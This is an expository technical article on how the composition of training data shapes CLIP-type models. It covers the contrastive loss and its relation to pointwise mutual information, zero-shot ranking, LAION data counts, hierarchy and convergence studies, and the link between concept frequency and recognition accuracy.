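# How training-data composition shapes what CLIP-type models treat as probable, salient and similar

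## What CLIP-type models are and what is claimed about their data

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training a model to match pictures with words. OpenAI released it in January 2021 with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of images and the text that happened to accompany them on the web, whereas image classifiers at the time usually learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. Once trained, CLIP can score how well any image matches any text. Similar models trained by other groups on other data include OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, and Google's SigLIP. The term "CLIP-type model" covers the whole family.

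Nobody selected those image-text pairs individually to represent the world in a balanced way. Some things appear in them millions of times and others hardly ever, and some things nearly always appear together. Engineers and scholars of culture have both studied how far this shapes what a trained model does, using rather different methods.

### Two encoders and one space

A CLIP-type model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, typically a list of 512 or 768 numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space they lie in is called the embedding space or latent space.

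Closeness, or proximity, in this space means cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every embedding has length one, the cosine equals the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

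Training proceeds in batches, which for OpenAI held 32,768 pairs each. The encoders embed every image and caption in the batch, and the program computes the cosine similarity between each image and each caption, which gives a square table of over a billion scores. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Every other cell counts as a mismatch, even where another image's caption would have fitted just as well. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal scores relative to the rest.

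The quantity that training minimises is the contrastive loss. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, define it for a batch of $N$ pairs. With $s_{ij}$ standing for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, their definition comes to

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/T)} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ki}/T)}
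$$

The first half amounts to a multiple-choice test: given image $i$, which of the $N$ captions came with it? The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right caption. If that share is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the image adds nothing to the loss. A model that spread its bets evenly over 32,768 captions would incur a loss of about 10.4 per image. The second half is the same test in the other direction, from caption to image. (SigLIP swaps the multiple choice for a separate yes-or-no decision on each cell of the table.)

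$T$ is the temperature, which sets how much a small difference in cosine matters. OpenAI started it at 0.07 and optimized it during training, with a floor of 0.01. At 0.01, a caption whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's gets a share about 7.4 times as large.

Meaning appears nowhere in this formula. The only information it takes from the data is which text came with which image.

### Zero-shot classification

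Once trained, a CLIP-type model can label images with no further training on the task, a procedure called zero-shot classification. Suppose someone wants to know whether a photograph of a husky shows a dog, a wolf or a fox. She writes a caption for each animal, such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder embeds the three captions, the image encoder embeds the photograph, and the model's answer is the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. To turn the cosines into percentages, she divides each by the temperature, raises $e$ to the result, and divides that by the sum of all three exponentials. The table gives invented scores at a temperature of 0.01, first for her three captions and then with a fourth added.

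| Candidate caption | Cosine similarity | Share among three | Share among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 87.6% | 11.7% |
| A photo of a wolf. | 0.25 | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| A photo of a fox. | 0.22 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| A photo of a husky. | 0.29 | (not listed) | 86.6% |

The score for "dog" drops from 88 percent to 12 when the list of candidate labels changes, although the photograph, the model and the cosine similarity between the photograph and "dog" stay the same. The percentages depend on the whole list and always add up to 100, so even a photograph of a teapot would get percentages for dog, wolf and fox. A CLIP-type model therefore gives no probability to a concept on its own, and "probable" can only mean ranked high among the candidates that somebody supplied. The model only ranks these candidates and does not generate captions or pictures.

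The wording of the candidate texts also affects accuracy. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the web images in the training data seldom come with just one word of text, so a bare label such as "dog" is an unusual input. Putting the label into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories.

### Where the pairs come from

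Hardly anyone wrote these captions to train a model. The code that places an image on a web page can include alt text, which screen readers speak aloud for blind visitors and browsers show when the image fails to load. A program can therefore go through billions of pages and collect each image with its alt text. The text sometimes describes the image, but often it is a product name, a stock phrase or a string of search terms. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the supervision from such text "weak and noisy".

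OpenAI trained CLIP on WebImageText, a set of about 400 million image-text pairs that it has never released. Its researchers searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to balance the set somewhat. Volunteers built the public counterpart, LAION-400M, because no open set of that size existed (*LAION-400M*, 2021). It holds 400 million English pairs from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021, according to TensorFlow's catalogue of data sets.

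Researchers can count words in LAION's captions and train models on the same captions. OpenAI has not released the training data for its models, so researchers studying them have to use LAION's counts as a stand-in. No outsider can check how closely those counts match OpenAI's data.

The simplest count is how often a word appears. Co-occurrence, the appearance of two things in the same pair, needs more care, because two common words will share many captions by accident. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. For two words $c_1$ and $c_2$,

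$$
\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}
$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that a caption contains the word and $p(c_1,c_2)$ the probability that it contains both. Take a million invented captions, with "beach" in 10,000 of them and "umbrella" in 5,000. If the words were independent, about 50 captions would contain both. If 400 do, the ratio is 8 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is about 2.1. Now let "stapler" appear in 1,000 captions, just one of which also mentions a beach. Chance alone would give 10, so the PMI is about −2.3. A score of zero means that the words meet exactly as often as chance would have it.

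In their printed definitions, Qu and Xie divide by the number of distinct words and word pairs, where one would expect the number of captions. This shifts every PMI by the same amount, so the pairs stay in the same order, but a PMI of zero no longer indicates independence. A more serious limit is that they count words in captions as a proxy for things in images, and a caption can leave out much of what its image shows.

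### The quasi-archive

In *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (February 2026), Philippe Boisnard of the University of Paris 8 compared how three CLIP-type models placed 301 artworks. To explain their disagreements, he hypothesizes that training sets work as "quasi-archives". In his account, they do not fix what can be said, but their "regularities, co-occurrences, and systematic exclusions" shape which things become salient, which are probable and which are "proximate", or close together, in the latent space.

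The term "archive" comes from the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who defined it in his 1969 book *The Archaeology of Knowledge* as "the law of what can be said", meaning the rules by which certain statements appear at a certain time while others never do. He does not mean the documents that a culture has kept, or the institutions that keep them. Foucault's archive is whatever explains why people in a given period said these particular things out of everything that grammar allowed. A language doesn't explain this, because it permits an endless number of sentences, most of which nobody will ever utter. A corpus doesn't explain it either, because it is only the collection of sentences that people did utter. The same rules also govern how statements group together and which of them last.

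Foucault's examples come largely from the history of the sciences. In his account, Buffon and Linnaeus, two eighteenth-century naturalists, could disagree because they were working with the same field of objects and concepts. Benoît de Maillet wrote more than a century before Darwin. Even if the two stated the principle of evolution in identical words, Foucault holds that they would not be making the same statement, because the rules around the words had changed.

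On its face, LAION-400M is a collection of scraped documents, which is what Foucault excluded from his idea of the archive. Boisnard answers this by focusing on the patterns across the image-text pairs, and he writes that CLIP models absorb rules of formation rather than contents. The "quasi-" is still an important qualification. Foucault's archive fixes what can be said, whereas Boisnard denies that a data set does so. Foucault also warns in *The Archeology of Knowledge* that what he calls regularity does not indicate frequency or probability, since a statement made once is as regular as one that everybody repeats. The patterns that contrastive training picks up, however, are entirely statistical. The borrowed vocabulary therefore lends no support to Boisnard's claim, and measurements on CLIP can count for or against that claim without bearing on Foucault's.

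Boisnard also holds that the effects he has in mind are not directly traceable to the statistics of the data, because they arise from the way associations become entangled during training. Taken strictly, this would mean that counting what is in the data cannot reveal them. But part of the claim can be tested, because researchers can count frequencies and co-occurrences, at least in a public data set, and can find some exclusions by comparing a data set with its source material.

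### Four questions to test

Boisnard supports the idea that data do not fix what can be said by noting that a model "can generate statements absent from the dataset". A model that only ranks cannot generate statements. The nearest equivalent is that its text encoder will return a vector for any caption a user types. It will also return one for gibberish, so this condition is very easy to meet.

A model can represent a difference between images or texts if that difference can be recovered from their embeddings. Researchers often check this with a linear probe, which means freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier on its embeddings with labelled examples. If the classifier can tell two kinds of thing apart, the embeddings contain the information needed to distinguish them. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares probes with zero-shot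 classification on the same embeddings and reports zero-shot results 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most of its data sets. Some of that gap probably arises because the probe learns from its labelled examples how a benchmark uses its labels. Even so, an embedding can evidently hold distinctions that ranking captions does not reveal.

What a model ranks high is therefore a separate question from what it can distinguish. A model might separate two species of finch almost perfectly under a probe and still rank the more common species' name first for both. If the claim is right, changing the mix of training pairs should change the rankings, even where the model can still make the distinction. If the rankings stay the same when the counts change, this part of the claim is wrong.

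Salience is how much each feature of an image or text affects its embedding. The model encodes a photograph of a red car in the snow as a single vector, and the car, its colour and the snow can all affect that vector. To compare the salience of colour and object, one can change only the car's colour, then replace the car with a horse, and compare how far the embedding moves each time. It is harder to establish whether the training data cause the difference, since the design of the encoder and the loss could also produce it.

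One can easily measure how close two embeddings are by computing their cosine. Boisnard treats this closeness as a geometric fact, and the similarity of the things the embeddings stand for as an interpretation of that fact. "Surgeon" and "physician" might lie close together because the words mean nearly the same, and "surgeon" and "scalpel" because they often appear in the same captions. A cosine alone does not distinguish the two cases, so a test of the claim has to compare proximities with counts from the training data, or change the data and train again.

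## How contrastive training turns pair counts into distances

If a model minimized the contrastive loss perfectly, the cosine similarity between any image and caption, divided by the temperature, would equal their PMI plus a constant. PMI here compares an image with a whole caption instead of one word with another. This result follows from a short probability derivation, which also explains why a very common caption need not rank high.

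### From the loss to the PMI

Take one image $x$ and a batch of $N$ captions. One caption came with $x$. The other $N-1$ came with other images, so their wording has nothing to do with $x$. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an image like $x$ comes with caption $y$, and $p(y)$ the share of caption $y$ in the whole training set. If caption $i$ is the true one, the probability of getting exactly this batch of captions is

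$$
p(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j\neq i} p(y_j) \;=\; \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p(y_i)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{N} p(y_j)
$$

The product on the right is the same whichever caption is the true one, so it cancels in any comparison between candidates. That leaves the ratio $r(x,y) = p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, which is how many times more often the caption appears with this image than with images in general. The probability that caption $i$ is the true one is its ratio divided by the sum of all $N$ ratios.

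The loss averages the negative logarithm of the share that the model gives to the true caption. Such an average is lowest when the shares equal the true probabilities, just as a weather forecaster whose score is the logarithm of her stated probability does best by stating the real one. In the best possible model, therefore,

$$
\frac{\exp(s(x,y_i)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(s(x,y_k)/T)} = \frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_k r(x,y_k)}
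\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{s(x,y)}{T} = \ln r(x,y) + c(x) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + c(x)
$$

The term $c(x)$ appears because adding the same amount to all of an image's scores leaves its shares unchanged. The other half of the loss, which matches captions to images, gives the same result with a term that depends only on the caption. Both results can hold only if the term is the same constant for every image and caption.

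*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's two-sided loss in the limit of very large batches. The largest amount by which any model can then reduce the loss, compared with guessing uniformly at random, is the mutual information, which is the average PMI over the true pairs.

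### A table of a hundred pairs

A hypothetical training set contains 100 image-caption pairs, each with a one-word caption. Fifty of the images show beaches, with 30 captioned "surfboard" and 20 "holiday". The other fifty show ski slopes, with 30 captioned "skis" and 20 "holiday". For simplicity, all beach images count as one kind of image and all ski images as another.

| Kind of image | "surfboard" | "holiday" | "skis" |
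|---|---|---|---|
| Beach (50) | 30 pairs, PMI log 2 | 20 pairs, PMI 0 | 0 pairs, PMI −∞ |
| Ski slope (50) | 0 pairs, PMI −∞ | 20 pairs, PMI 0 | 30 pairs, PMI log 2 |

"Surfboard" makes up 30 percent of all captions but 60 percent of the captions on beach images, so its ratio is 2 and its PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. "Holiday" is the most common caption, but it makes up 40 percent of captions both overall and on beach images, so its ratio is 1 and its PMI is 0. "Skis" never captions a beach image, so its ratio is 0 and its PMI is minus infinity.

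Given a beach image and these three captions, a perfect model would assign two thirds to "surfboard", one third to "holiday" and nothing to "skis". In the data, the proportions are 60, 40 and 0 percent. The model's shares differ because a frequent caption is often a wrong answer as well as a right one, and the two effects cancel. Suppose 40 of the 50 beach images had the caption "holiday" and only 10 had "surfboard", with the ski images' captions split the same way. Every PMI in the table would stay the same, and the model would still rank "surfboard" first.

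For a CLIP-type model, a "probable" caption is ideally one that is specific to a kind of image, and the caption's overall frequency doesn't affect its ranking. Finding the most frequent label for that kind of image requires adding the label frequencies back. Uesaka and colleagues do this when they build a classifier from the embeddings, by adding the logarithm of each label's frequency to its score. They prove that if the similarities equal the PMI, this classifier comes close to the best possible one under fairly mild conditions on the captions.

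Even a perfect model would have a high loss on these 100 pairs. The average PMI is 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.42. With batches of 32,768 pairs drawn from this distribution, a perfect model would reduce the loss per image only from 10.4, the loss from guessing evenly, to about 10.0. Thousands of other captions in the batch would fit each image equally well.

### Fitting the table into the space

No real model can produce a score of minus infinity. At a temperature of 0.01, the scaled similarity lies between −100 and 100, which is wide enough for the finite scores. In a set of 400 million pairs, the highest possible PMI, for a unique image with a unique caption, is about 19.8. A PMI difference of log 2 corresponds to a cosine difference of only 0.007, so small gaps between cosines can reflect real differences in the data.

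The number of dimensions is a tighter limit. A table with a row for each of 400 million images and a column for each caption has $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ cells. Embeddings of 512 numbers each provide one number for roughly every 400,000 cells. Uesaka and colleagues express the limit in terms of rank, the fewest patterns that add up to a given table. A pattern gives each image one number and each caption one number, and fills each cell with their product. One pattern might give beach images +1 and ski images −1, "surfboard" a positive number, "skis" a negative one and "holiday" zero. Vectors of $d$ numbers can represent $d$ patterns, plus one for the constant. If the PMI table requires more patterns than that, the embeddings can't reproduce every cell correctly.

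According to *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), the approximation of the PMI table with the smallest squared error, for a fixed number of dimensions, keeps the table's strongest patterns and drops the rest. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a reformulated loss, where minimizing the loss amounts to compressing a normalized table of image-text co-occurrences. Real training doesn't minimize squared error, so these results describe a tendency. They suggest that a model will keep broad contrasts that appear in many pairs, such as beach against snow, at the expense of fine ones that appear in only a few.

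Uesaka and colleagues loosened the limit by having each encoder produce a weighted set of vectors instead of one, and comparing the sets with a more flexible similarity function. With about three million training pairs, average linear-probe accuracy on 13 benchmarks rose from 67.0 percent to 68.2 or 69.0, depending on the function. A variant that used sets of vectors with the ordinary dot product reached 67.4. Compression seems to lower accuracy, but a gain of one or two points is small for a change that directly targets compression.

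### Words that never share a caption

So far the table shows only how close images are to captions. We can see what it implies for two captions by changing 15 of the 30 "surfboard" captions to "sandcastle".

| Kind of image | "surfboard" | "sandcastle" | "holiday" | "skis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach (50) | 15 pairs, log 2 | 15 pairs, log 2 | 20 pairs, 0 | 0 pairs, −∞ |
| Ski slope (50) | 0 pairs, −∞ | 0 pairs, −∞ | 20 pairs, 0 | 30 pairs, log 2 |

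"Surfboard" and "sandcastle" never appear in the same caption, so their PMI is minus infinity when computed from word pairs, as Qu and Xie do. But their columns in the table are identical, so a perfect model must give both words the same similarity to any given image. If the image vectors span the space, only one vector can meet all those requirements, so the two words share that vector and have a cosine similarity of 1.

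Two words co-occur directly when they appear in the same image-caption pair, and indirectly when they appear in different pairs with the same kinds of image. The contrastive loss compares images with captions, not captions with each other, so it has no term that draws two words together merely because they share a caption. But words that share a caption also share its image, so direct co-occurrence usually brings indirect co-occurrence with it. Words can also co-occur indirectly while rarely sharing a caption. People seldom write "sofa" and "couch" in one caption, but they use both words for much the same pictures.

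Counting how often words appear together in captions can therefore miss why two words have close vectors. Such a count would show no link between "surfboard" and "sandcastle", even though their vectors coincide. The example exaggerates, because it treats all beach images as alike. Photographs of surfboards and sandcastles look different, and an encoder that picks up the difference will give the two words different columns and different vectors. How close two words end up depends on both the training pairs and how finely the image encoder distinguishes between images.

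### Broad and narrow concepts

In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined a case where indirect co-occurrence should produce a recognisable pattern of distances. A photograph of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the caption "dog" is paired with photographs of labradors, corgis and every other breed. In a tidy hierarchy, "dog" would lie closer to each breed than to anything outside its branch, such as a kind of bird.

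They tested this on ImageNet photographs with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. For each broad concept, they set a threshold at the similarity of its least similar descendant, adjusted for outliers. They then calculated the percentage of concepts outside the branch that were at least that similar to the broad concept. A perfect hierarchy scores 0. As a control, they scored each set of embeddings against a shuffled hierarchy.

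| Image representation | Violations, true hierarchy | Violations, shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| CLIP image encoder with random weights | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Part of the hierarchy is already present in the pixels of related images before captions have any effect, and the training pairs sharpen it. Text embeddings start with many violations of the hierarchy and have few only after training, so the training pairs have to supply it.

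To explain how contrastive training turns pair counts into distances, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the image vectors stay fixed and only the text vectors move. Instead of requiring every vector to have length one, they used regularisation, a loss term that penalises long vectors. With strong regularisation, the best vector for a caption is approximately a multiple of the average of the image vectors paired with it, minus a multiple of the average of all image vectors. This subtraction is also one possible explanation for the modality gap.

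The hundred pairs in the first table make a small hierarchy, with "holiday" as the broad concept and "surfboard" and "skis" as the narrow ones. If $b$ and $k$ are the average vectors of the beach and ski images, their formula gives, up to a common factor,

$$
\text{surfboard} \approx 14.2\,b - 15.8\,k, \qquad
\text{skis} \approx 14.2\,k - 15.8\,b, \qquad
\text{holiday} \approx 1.7\,b + 1.7\,k
$$

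The vector for "surfboard" points towards the beach images and away from the ski images. The vector for "holiday" points midway between the two sets of images and is very short, which matches its PMI of 0 with both.

Under further assumptions, including captions that cover all the narrow concepts evenly, they prove that wherever the image vectors follow the hierarchy by a sufficient margin, the text vectors do too. When they reassigned the broader captions in synthetic data to different images but kept each caption's frequency, violations of the hierarchy among the text vectors rose substantially, so the structure must have come from the pairings. In the same simplified model, concepts that never appear in a caption all receive the same vector, whatever their images look like. The proof doesn't cover joint training of both encoders or explain why pixels show a hierarchy in the first place.

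### A separate decision for each pair

SigLIP makes a yes-or-no decision on each cell of the batch table by computing the probability that the image and caption came as a pair. It multiplies the cosine by a learned scale $t$ (in effect one divided by the temperature), adds a learned bias $b$, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

A batch of $B$ pairs contains $B$ true cells and $B(B-1)$ mismatched ones. Before anything is known about the image or the caption, the odds of a match are 1 to $B-1$. The evidence of the particular image and caption multiplies those odds by the same ratio $r(x,y)$ as before. The logarithm of the odds is what a sigmoid model has to learn, so at the optimum

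$$
t\,s(x,y) + b = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) - \ln(B-1)
$$

*FLAM* (2025), a paper on matching language to sound, gives this derivation and uses it to explain why the original SigLIP paper, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), starts the bias at −10. For a batch of 32,768, $-\ln(B-1)$ is about −10.4. The SigLIP paper's own reason is practical, that training otherwise begins with large corrections for the many mismatches.

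The ideal solution is thus the same PMI table, except for the constant. With CLIP's loss, adding the same amount to all the scores leaves every share unchanged, so only differences between candidates matter. With the sigmoid loss, the overall level matters too. If the bias equals $-\ln(B-1)$, a cosine of zero means that the image and caption occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. A SigLIP score therefore has some meaning without other candidates to compare, but it still concerns pairs in a batch. For example, the model should put the odds that a beach image and "surfboard" are a true pair at just 2 to 32,767, even though they fit perfectly well.

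SigLIP and CLIP differ in a similar way on a finite training set when the temperature (and SigLIP's bias) can adjust freely. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that the sigmoid loss can fall to zero when a single threshold for all images separates the cosines of true pairs from those of mismatched pairs. The image-to-caption half of CLIP's loss can fall to zero even if each image has a different threshold. A trained SigLIP model came close to having a single threshold on ImageNet's validation photographs.

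### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If training recovers the statistics of which things occur together, then models trained on quite different material might learn the same similarities, provided the material reflects the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks grow more capable, they converge towards a common statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and media differ.

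Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes an idealised world of discrete events. Images and texts each record these events one-to-one, so no information is lost. One model is trained only on images and another only on texts, each to distinguish pairs of records from events close together in time from pairs picked at random. By the derivation above, each model's similarities equal the PMI of its records plus a constant. One-to-one records preserve probabilities, so the two PMI tables are identical and the models' similarities agree. Reproducing the table exactly also requires the probabilities to be smooth enough, a condition that Huh and colleagues call somewhat strict.

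They tested the idea on colours by sampling 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They counted how often each pair of colours occurred together, computed the PMI, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that a high PMI meant a short distance. For comparison, they took the embeddings of sentences containing 20 colour words from two language models. After rotation and rescaling, both arrangements looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space designed to match the differences that people perceive. The pixel arrangement used no neural network, so the counts alone contained a good part of the perceived similarity. However, the comparison was made by eye and covers few colours. Colour also suits the argument unusually well, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

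Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by measuring how many nearest neighbours an image and its caption shared. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They concede that captions do not record everything in an image. When they varied caption length, more detailed captions gave higher overlap.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for the agreement that arises when images and captions are paired at random. After the correction, agreement between nearest neighbours still grew with model size, but the growth largely disappeared from measures that compare all distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods.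 They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the samples, and found that agreement grew with model size there too. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened and the growth flattened.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) partly disputes both readings. About 88 percent of the tree links that two models shared only joined a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the simpler measure. The paper also shows that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend, because it was applied to the best score over all layers of a network. When the layers were fixed at the middle or the end, agreement on distances still changed with size in the same direction as before. It remains open whether models converge on the whole arrangement.

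In an idealised model, two learners with different contrastive losses provably learn the same relation from the same kind of data, but transform it differently. If the first learner's squared distance between two items is $D$, the second's is $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a temperature. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become about 0.36 and 1.73, so their order stays the same but their ratio falls from 10 to less than 5. This matters when interpreting cosines, because even when the data determine which of two concepts is closer to a third, the loss can determine by how much. Several of the theorem's predictions failed in tests on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

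*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies how training pairs shape the embeddings of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by giving matching embeddings to two views of the same thing. It proves that JEPAs trained separately on images and on texts learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world. Where the pairs differ, the size of the difference limits how far the embeddings can diverge. This theorem too assumes a finite world and perfect training. The paper also reports an experiment that kept the texts and the encoder the same and changed only what counted as a pair. In all but a few comparisons, pairing two descriptions of one scene gave better agreement with image models than pairing two fragments of one description. These are not CLIP-type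 models, but the experiment isolates the effect of pairing, which counting pairs cannot do.

### What the derivation assumes

The PMI result assumes that the wrong captions in a batch are a fair sample of all captions. If every batch contained only beach images, "surfboard" would be as common among the wrong captions as among the right ones, and its PMI with a beach image would fall from log 2 to 0. Deleting the 50 ski pairs from the training set would have the same effect, even though every beach pair would remain. A score therefore depends on the other pairs used for comparison as well as on the pairs that contain the image or the word.

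This account also assumes unlimited data and encoders that can produce whatever vectors the optimum requires. Real photographs hardly ever repeat, so the table for a web data set has one row per photograph, each with a single filled cell, and nothing in it groups photographs into kinds. Bangachev and colleagues study this situation with realistic numbers of pairs and dimensions, such as the roughly ten billion pairs and thousand dimensions of SigLIP 2. They find a family of arrangements that bring the loss to zero, including some that place "sandcastle" near "surfboard" and others that place them far apart. The grouping into kinds must come from elsewhere, presumably from encoders that give similar photographs similar vectors and from captions that reuse the same words.

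Word frequency also matters when data are limited, because PMI estimates based on few pairs are unreliable. A word that appears once in the hundred pairs, with a beach image, has a PMI of log 2 with beaches, the same as "surfboard", whose PMI is based on 30 pairs. The single pair could easily be a coincidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) looked for such noise by comparing how language models and text-embedding models arrange common English words. The models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones, a pattern consistent with an error inversely proportional to the square root of frequency. A word 100 times as frequent would then have a tenth of the error. The paper did not measure CLIP's image-text scores, but the same statistical reasoning applies to any similarity that a model estimates from a handful of pairs.

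## How often a concept appears and how well it is recognised

A perfect CLIP-type model would ignore how frequent a caption is overall, but real models have only noisy estimates of pointwise mutual information for rare words. This should make them recognise common things more accurately than rare ones, but it would not necessarily make them choose common names too often. Most studies of frequency have measured only accuracy.

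### Counting concepts in the training pairs

A model trained on web data may have seen thousands of captioned photographs of the things in a "zero-shot" test. For this reason, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) doubted that "zero-shot" models can recognise things they have never seen. The paper listed 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation data sets, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", and counted how many training pairs contained each one.

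They reduced the words in the captions to their dictionary forms and indexed them, so that searching for a multi-word name returned every caption containing all of its words. They tagged the images with a network called RAM++ and accepted only tags with a confidence of at least 0.7, which avoids false hits but misses some true ones. An image-caption pair counted towards a concept's frequency only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image.

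They counted concepts in LAION-400M and three smaller sets. CC-3M and CC-12M hold about 3 and 12 million captioned web images, and YFCC-15M holds 15 million Flickr photographs. Every set had a long tail, with a few very common concepts and over two thirds extremely rare. Largely the same concepts were rare in each set, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. This makes it more plausible that LAION's counts can stand in for those of OpenAI's unreleased data.

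Udandarao and colleagues then tested ten CLIP models trained on these sets. The table gives average classification accuracy for the four that use the ViT-B-16 image encoder architecture.

| Training set | 0 pairs found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
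| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rises by several points each time a concept's frequency grows tenfold, a roughly log-linear relation. The trend also appeared with other encoders and caption wordings, and when concepts were counted only in captions or only in images. In CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dipped for concepts with more than 10,000 pairs. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because many very common names are ambiguous ("watch", "bear") or cover things that look very different ("dog").

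### What equal gains cost

If $f$ is the number of pairs that contain a concept, a log-linear relation has the form

$$
\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10} f
$$

where $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. To gain $\Delta$ points, one has to multiply $f$ by $10^{\Delta/b}$. For LAION-400M, accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so $b$ is about 6.2. A gain of 10 points then takes about 41 times as many pairs, and a gain of 20 points about 1,700 times as many. A concept with 100 pairs would need 4,100 for the first gain and roughly 170,000 for the second. Doubling the pairs adds less than 2 points. This is why Udandarao and colleagues write of an exponential need for data.

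The straight line is only an approximation, since the three steps for LAION-400M are 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points. A more serious problem is that the calculation compares different concepts instead of measuring how one concept's accuracy changes when pairs are added for it.

Recognition probably depends on more than a concept's own pairs. In the table, the LAION-400M model did better on concepts with at most ten pairs (52 percent) than the CC-3M model did on concepts with thousands (39 percent). Most of this difference presumably comes from the rest of the training data. An encoder that has learned what beaks and wing bars look like from millions of pictures of other birds needs fewer pictures of a particular finch.

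The LAION-400M model reached 52 percent on concepts with no counted pairs. Some of these concepts probably did appear, but the cautious tagging missed them. In other cases, the model may have relied on related words or ruled out the other candidates.

### Similarity, difficulty and scale

Models might recognise common concepts well only because a large set of training images is likely to include some that closely resemble the test images. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with a CLIP model trained on a version of LAION without duplicates or the 50 million images most similar to test images. Accuracy fell sharply overall, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

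Neither control accounts for how hard a concept is to recognise. The rare concepts are often species of bird and snake or types of aircraft, which are hard to tell apart however many examples a model is trained on. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, including the Cassin's finch and the Falcon 900 jet, into a test called Let It Wag! A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 60 percent on ImageNet but 33 percent on this test, although it had fewer candidate labels to choose from. Rarity and difficulty could both have contributed to the drop.

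The gap is smaller for stronger models. The best of the 40 models tested scored 72 percent on Let It Wag! and 83 percent on ImageNet. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they trained on 100 billion examples. Scores on common benchmarks, which they describe as Western-centric, largely stopped improving at that scale, while scores on tasks that test cultural diversity still rose. They attribute the difference to the rare concepts that only a very large data set covers.

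### Rare things and rare names

A thing can be common in photographs even if one of its names is rare in captions. For *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore asked a language model for each concept's synonyms and searched LAION's captions for all of them. They used a second language model to remove false matches, such as "tiger shark" and "Tiger Woods" in a search for tigers. They too found a long tail of rare concepts, and lower accuracy on those concepts. CLIP's accuracy was below 10 percent on more than ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, including the night snake.

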